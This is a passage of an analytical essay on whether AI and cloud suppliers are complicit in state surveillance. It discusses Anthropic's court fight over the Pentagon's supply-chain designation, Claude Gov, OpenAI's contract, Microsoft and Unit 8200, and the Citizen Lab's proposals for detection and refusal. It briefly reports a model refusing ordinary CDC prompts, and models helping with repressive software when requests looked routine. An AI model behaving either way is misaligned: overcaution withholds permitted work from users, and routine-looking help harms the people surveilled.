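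The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On September 25 they upheld the designation, two to one.

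The 2018 law in that case has a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover the risk that anyone, even with noble intentions, might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" such manipulation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

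Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" referred to deliberate, deceptive subversion, not to a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product's use. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request.

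Neither court had to decide whether a supplier would be complicit in surveillance it allowed, but the case is relevant to any rule that expects suppliers to learn what their customers are doing. One of Michael's reasons for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, news reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The government still counted the question against the company, which will presumably make other suppliers more reluctant to ask such questions.

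Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the business it lost because of the designation in the billions of dollars. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a company that gave in to a threat of this size would be less responsible because it would not have acted entirely freely, and one that the government had legally compelled to supply its model would be less responsible still.

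### A model made for national security

Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models dedicated to national security users, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls "specially tailored." The tailoring affected what the models would do. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

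Claude Gov is therefore tailored in the adaptation sense, but that alone does not make Anthropic complicit in whatever the Department did with it. Reading intercepted messages about a foreign army's plans is ordinary intelligence work, and adapting a model to do it well is not a wrong in itself. Under the tailoring test as defined here, a supplier is complicit only if it adapted its product to the *wrongful* use. A looser test, based only on whether a supplier customized its product for a security service, would be over-inclusive because it would also cover adaptations for ordinary intelligence work.

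Even the careful version of the test is hard to apply if a customer switches from a legitimate use to a wrongful one. A model that reads intercepted messages about foreign troops without refusing will probably do the same with messages about protesters at home. Suppose the Department broke its contract and used Claude Gov to profile American demonstrators. Anthropic would have adapted the model to sorting intercepted messages but not to that choice of targets. Whether Anthropic passes the test depends on how narrowly one describes the use, which the test doesn't specify. It seems more sensible to ask what Anthropic knew, what it had forbidden and what it could do about the breach.

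Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, it has about as little control over the model as the supplier of an open-weight model would, although outsiders can't download Claude Gov. The limits on use are purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts, and it can't change the model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov's monitoring system records risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to them and the system can't interrupt the model.

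The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed out that the two differ in that the Department will want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines." In judging complicity, each upgrade would therefore count as a new decision by Anthropic. If Anthropic learned of a breach from the press, it couldn't stop the model already in use, but it could decline to supply the next one.

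### OpenAI's contract and purchased data

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Irion (2026) writes in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that within days the company was "scrambling to clarify" that the contract would limit surveillance of US citizens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early March that the two sides would add wording to rule out the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on purchased personal data.

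The mention of purchased data matters because American agencies can buy a lot of information that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that the rule covers only data they compel a company to produce, not data they buy. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

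According to Just Security, the Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. A company and the Pentagon could therefore both sincerely say that their contract bans mass domestic surveillance while the Pentagon uses the company's model to search millions of Americans' movements. The ACLU and CDT, two civil-liberties groups, write in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, that no US statute stops agencies from buying this data. In 2024, the House passed a bill to restrict the practice, but the Senate didn't take it up.

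General-purpose models make the purchased data more useful. Older analysis platforms, such as Palantir's Gotham, typically linked records that shared a name or a phone number. Just Security points out that even an off-the-shelf language model can also work from messy text. An analyst could ask it who in a dataset is likely to attend a particular protest. The answer might be wrong, but an official who fears blame for missing something may act on it anyway.

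OpenAI's added wording is better than a bare ban on mass domestic surveillance because it mentions purchased data, but the word "intentional" weakens it. An analyst who searches a foreign dataset and comes across thousands of Americans may not have intended to spy on them, and foreign intelligence programs already collect Americans' communications this way.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use." So Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon short of AI, and Hegseth had already told the company that he had many other vendors. The refusal may still have had an effect, because the argument over Anthropic's red lines gave OpenAI a strong reason to publicize its own limits. Even if it had no effect, Gardner's point about arms dealers applies here.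 Other companies' willingness would not have excused Anthropic if it had agreed to a use that it believed was wrong.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) urged Anthropic not to give in and urged all other technology companies to refuse to become tools of surveillance. This goes further than its position in the Cisco case, where it sought liability mainly for companies that had designed products to target people. The two positions are consistent, because a group can want companies to refuse to supply things that the law would not punish them for supplying.

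### People outside the United States

Anthropic's red line protected Americans from mass domestic surveillance, but its terms for defense work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei said publicly that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Irion objects that the companies debated only domestic mass surveillance, not mass surveillance as such. American constitutional law does not limit the interception of foreigners' communications abroad, and American legislation expressly authorizes some of it. A journalist in Berlin or Nairobi therefore gets no protection from a promise about domestic surveillance and little from a promise to obey US law.

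There are good reasons to allow some foreign intelligence work that would be unacceptable at home. A government has unusual power over people inside its borders, since it can arrest them, tax them and take away their children. States also have a legitimate need to learn what foreign armies and armed groups are planning. But these reasons don't justify treating all foreigners as fair targets. The Chinese state security bureau that asked Claude for the route of a march in Vancouver was also gathering information abroad, and Anthropic regarded that as repression.

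Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame does not include nationality. If a government uses a model to track a peaceful critic in order to intimidate him, the wrong is about as bad whatever his nationality. A more consistent red line would depend on whom the government is watching and why. It would allow surveillance of a foreign military unit but not of a foreign newspaper's sources. Such a line would be harder to write into a contract, and a defense ministry would be less likely to accept it.

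Irion also doubts that contracts will work at all, and thinks that only limits built into the model would be a reliable deterrent. The Claude Gov case supports the doubt about contracts, since Anthropic had no way to check whether the Department was keeping its promise. But Irion is too optimistic about built-in limits, given how often models in Hall's tests helped with repressive software when the request looked routine.

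### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025 with its cloud computing service, Azure, which is even more general than a language model. In August, the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The calls came from ordinary people in Gaza and the West Bank, not just suspects.

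In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a new review after the Guardian's report. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including details of the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology to facilitate the mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

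Smith based the decision on a rule about use, not on tailoring. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200 used a customized, separate area of Azure and that Microsoft engineers had helped to secure it, which gave some basis for arguing that Microsoft had adapted its product. But hospitals and banks also ask for secure storage, and it would be a stretch to call it a surveillance feature. Under the tailoring test, Microsoft could have defended itself fairly well and kept the customer.

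The company also reached its decision without examining the recordings. Smith said that the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records and communications, not on customers' content. Journalists had reported what the data was, and the company used its records to check parts of their account. This suggests that suppliers can learn of abuses without reading everything their customers write, although Microsoft needed a newspaper's reporting to find out, years after the project began.

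Withdrawing the services had a limited effect. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The decision still ended Microsoft's part in storing the data, and showed that a large supplier can stop providing particular services to a military customer without ending the whole relationship.

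### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways a business can be involved in harm. These categories provide a way to describe how a supplier's position changes in cases like this one.

| Involvement | Example | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A company illegally sells its own users' private messages | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
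| It contributes to the harm | A company builds a list of dissidents for a police force that jails them | Stop its contribution, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help to put the harm right |
| Its products or services link it directly to the harm through a business relationship | A police force misuses an ordinary subscription without the supplier's knowledge | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

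A supplier that tailors its product to persecution will usually be contributing, while a supplier of an unmodified product will often start in the third row, where it has duties but does not have to provide a remedy. This resembles the tailoring test, except that a supplier can move from the third row to the second without changing its product.

In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a bank that learns a client is abusing people and fails over time to take reasonable steps may come to be facilitating the abuse, and so contributing to it. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells a security bureau an ordinary subscription to its model. When the bureau signs up, the company may at most be linked to the bureau's arrests. If the company's staff later read the bureau's requests for files on critics and do nothing for six months, the company is probably contributing,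 even though the model has not changed.

The change doesn't occur at a precise moment. A company needs time to check a report, and it may have good reason to try using its influence before withdrawing. Suppose the company supplying the model tells the bureau to stop profiling critics, blocks those requests and confirms that the profiling has ended. It might then do more good by staying than by leaving the bureau to a less careful rival. But a company could also claim to be using its influence just to keep earning fees, so it should be able to point to results.

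For Microsoft, this period reasonably starts no later than the Guardian's report in August 2025, and the company acted about seven weeks after that. Its critics would put the start earlier, since Microsoft employees had worked with the unit for years. Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts to Claude Gov, so it might remain merely linked to an abuse indefinitely. A company shouldn't be able to get that result just by agreeing not to look. There are good security reasons to keep outsiders away from classified prompts, but a supplier that accepts this restriction could ask for something in return, such as an independent inspector with security clearance who checks how the customer uses the model.

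### What the Citizen Lab researchers proposed

Transnational repression occurs when governments intimidate and silence critics living abroad. In October 2026, three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, used the Guiding Principles to set out what AI companies should do about it. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) bases its cases on Anthropic's September report. The researchers want companies to treat transnational repression as a separate threat from domestic surveillance and propaganda. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* groups their recommendations into three areas.

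The first request is for disclosure and notification. Pundyk and colleagues praise the detail in Anthropic's report, but note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be seeing similar operations, and that outsiders can't tell without standardized reporting. They also want companies to warn the people affected. Google and Apple already notify users targeted by state-backed hackers, but a dissident who appears in a file Claude helped write may never have used Claude. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

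A warning of this kind would have helped the organizers of the Vancouver march, who could have changed their meeting point. But a vague announcement that a government is using AI to watch a diaspora might frighten people into silence, which is what the government wants. Warnings are more useful if they include what the operators were looking for and what people can do about it, though too much detail might reveal to the operators how the company caught them.

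The second area is detection and refusal. The researchers advise companies to look for a combination of activities rather than rely on obvious keywords, since operators quickly learn to reword their requests. The combination is monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics. Each is common on its own. Marketing firms monitor social media, for example, and pollsters infer people's politics. Far fewer customers also want to know which of the people they have located are short of money or have relatives they worry about. The combination would still catch some journalists who investigate militias or trafficking gangs, so it is a better reason to review an account than to close it.

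The third area is preserving evidence, which could help connect arrests to files written with a model's help. If a company deletes a bureau's conversations after closing its account, a dissident later released from prison can't prove that the file existed. Preserved records could also show when the company first had reason to suspect the account, which matters under any rule based on knowledge. Companies have a reason to resist keeping these records, because they could also show that the company acted too slowly.

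Keeping such records is risky for the people in them, because an archive of files on dissidents, with addresses and family connections, would be worth stealing. A company could reduce the risk by encrypting the archive, limiting access to a few people and keeping records only from accounts it has closed because they were used for repression. By November 8, the publication that summarized the proposals had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

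### Standards that could supplement the test

The disputes with the Pentagon and Unit 8200, and the Citizen Lab proposals, involve five kinds of standard that a supplier can apply without asking whether it tailored anything.

| Standard | Cost to privacy | Cost to lawful users | With open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that forbid certain uses | None unless the supplier enforces them | Small, though vague terms may deter legitimate research | A license can include them, but the supplier rarely learns of a breach |
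| Checks on who the customer is | Customers must reveal their identity | Heavy for exiles and others who need anonymity | Fails for downloads, though companies that rent out access can check their own customers |
| Monitoring of use | High, because the supplier examines what customers write | False alarms, and self-censorship by journalists and lawyers | Fails on the user's own machines |
| Refusal by the model | Low, since no person has to read the request | The model turns away some legitimate requests | Works at first, but users can train it away |
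| Withdrawal of service | Little beyond the investigation that leads to it | Honest work by the same customer stops too | Impossible after release |

Use terms are the easiest measure to adopt and, on their own, the weakest. They are useful mainly because they settle in advance what the supplier has agreed to. A customer that has signed a ban on profiling critics can't easily complain when the supplier closes its account for doing so. The ban also makes it hard for the supplier to claim that it saw nothing wrong with the profiling.

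Customer checks and monitoring catch different people. A customer check will identify a bureau that openly signs a contract. It would have missed many of the operators in Anthropic's report, who hid behind VPNs and were detected only through their behavior. But monitoring everyone is intrusive, and it has the same problem with false matches as a police search for a few dissidents among a million accounts.

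Suppose a supplier has 10,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to bureaus that are profiling critics. Its detection software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other accounts, so it produces about 10,000 false alarms and fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Now suppose the supplier first picks out 20,000 accounts with some sign of a link to a security service, and that these include 80 of the 100 bureaus. If the software is equally accurate on this group, the result is:

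bureaus found = 0.90 × 80 = 72

false alarms = 0.001 × 19,920 ≈ 20

share of flags that are correct = 72 ÷ (72 + 20) ≈ 78%

The supplier misses 18 bureaus that it would have found by monitoring everyone, but it avoids monitoring 9,980,000 accounts, and its staff investigate about 92 accounts instead of 10,000. This is probably the better choice for most suppliers, provided the signs they use to select accounts are fair. A supplier that selected everyone who writes in Persian or Uyghur would be monitoring the communities it meant to protect.

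Refusal intrudes less on privacy than monitoring because the model has to process the request anyway. It mostly harms people whose legitimate requests look suspicious, and sometimes the dissidents themselves, as when the models that Liu and colleagues tested refused to help citizens with petitions. Refusal does little against work that looks routine, so it is most useful alongside monitoring.

Withdrawal is the only one of the five that ends the supplier's contribution, but the supplier needs the other four to know when to withdraw. Withdrawal also can't undo help already given, such as the software for the Malian platform, and a customer that stores data in the cloud can move it elsewhere. Giving notice lets the customer prepare, but cutting off service without warning may interrupt a hospital or a murder investigation that uses the same account. Disabling particular services, as Microsoft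 did, is a reasonable compromise if the supplier can tell the services apart.

The decision to release an open-weight model matters far more than anything the supplier can do afterwards. Before release, the supplier can test how well the model profiles people, train it to refuse, and withhold it if it would add greatly to what security services can already do. After release, it can still refuse to give the bureau technical support or a customized version. A company that rents out access to someone else's open-weight model runs it on its own computers, so it can check, monitor and cut off customers just as Anthropic can. That company could be complicit in what a bureau does through its service even if the model's developer, who has never heard of the bureau, is not.
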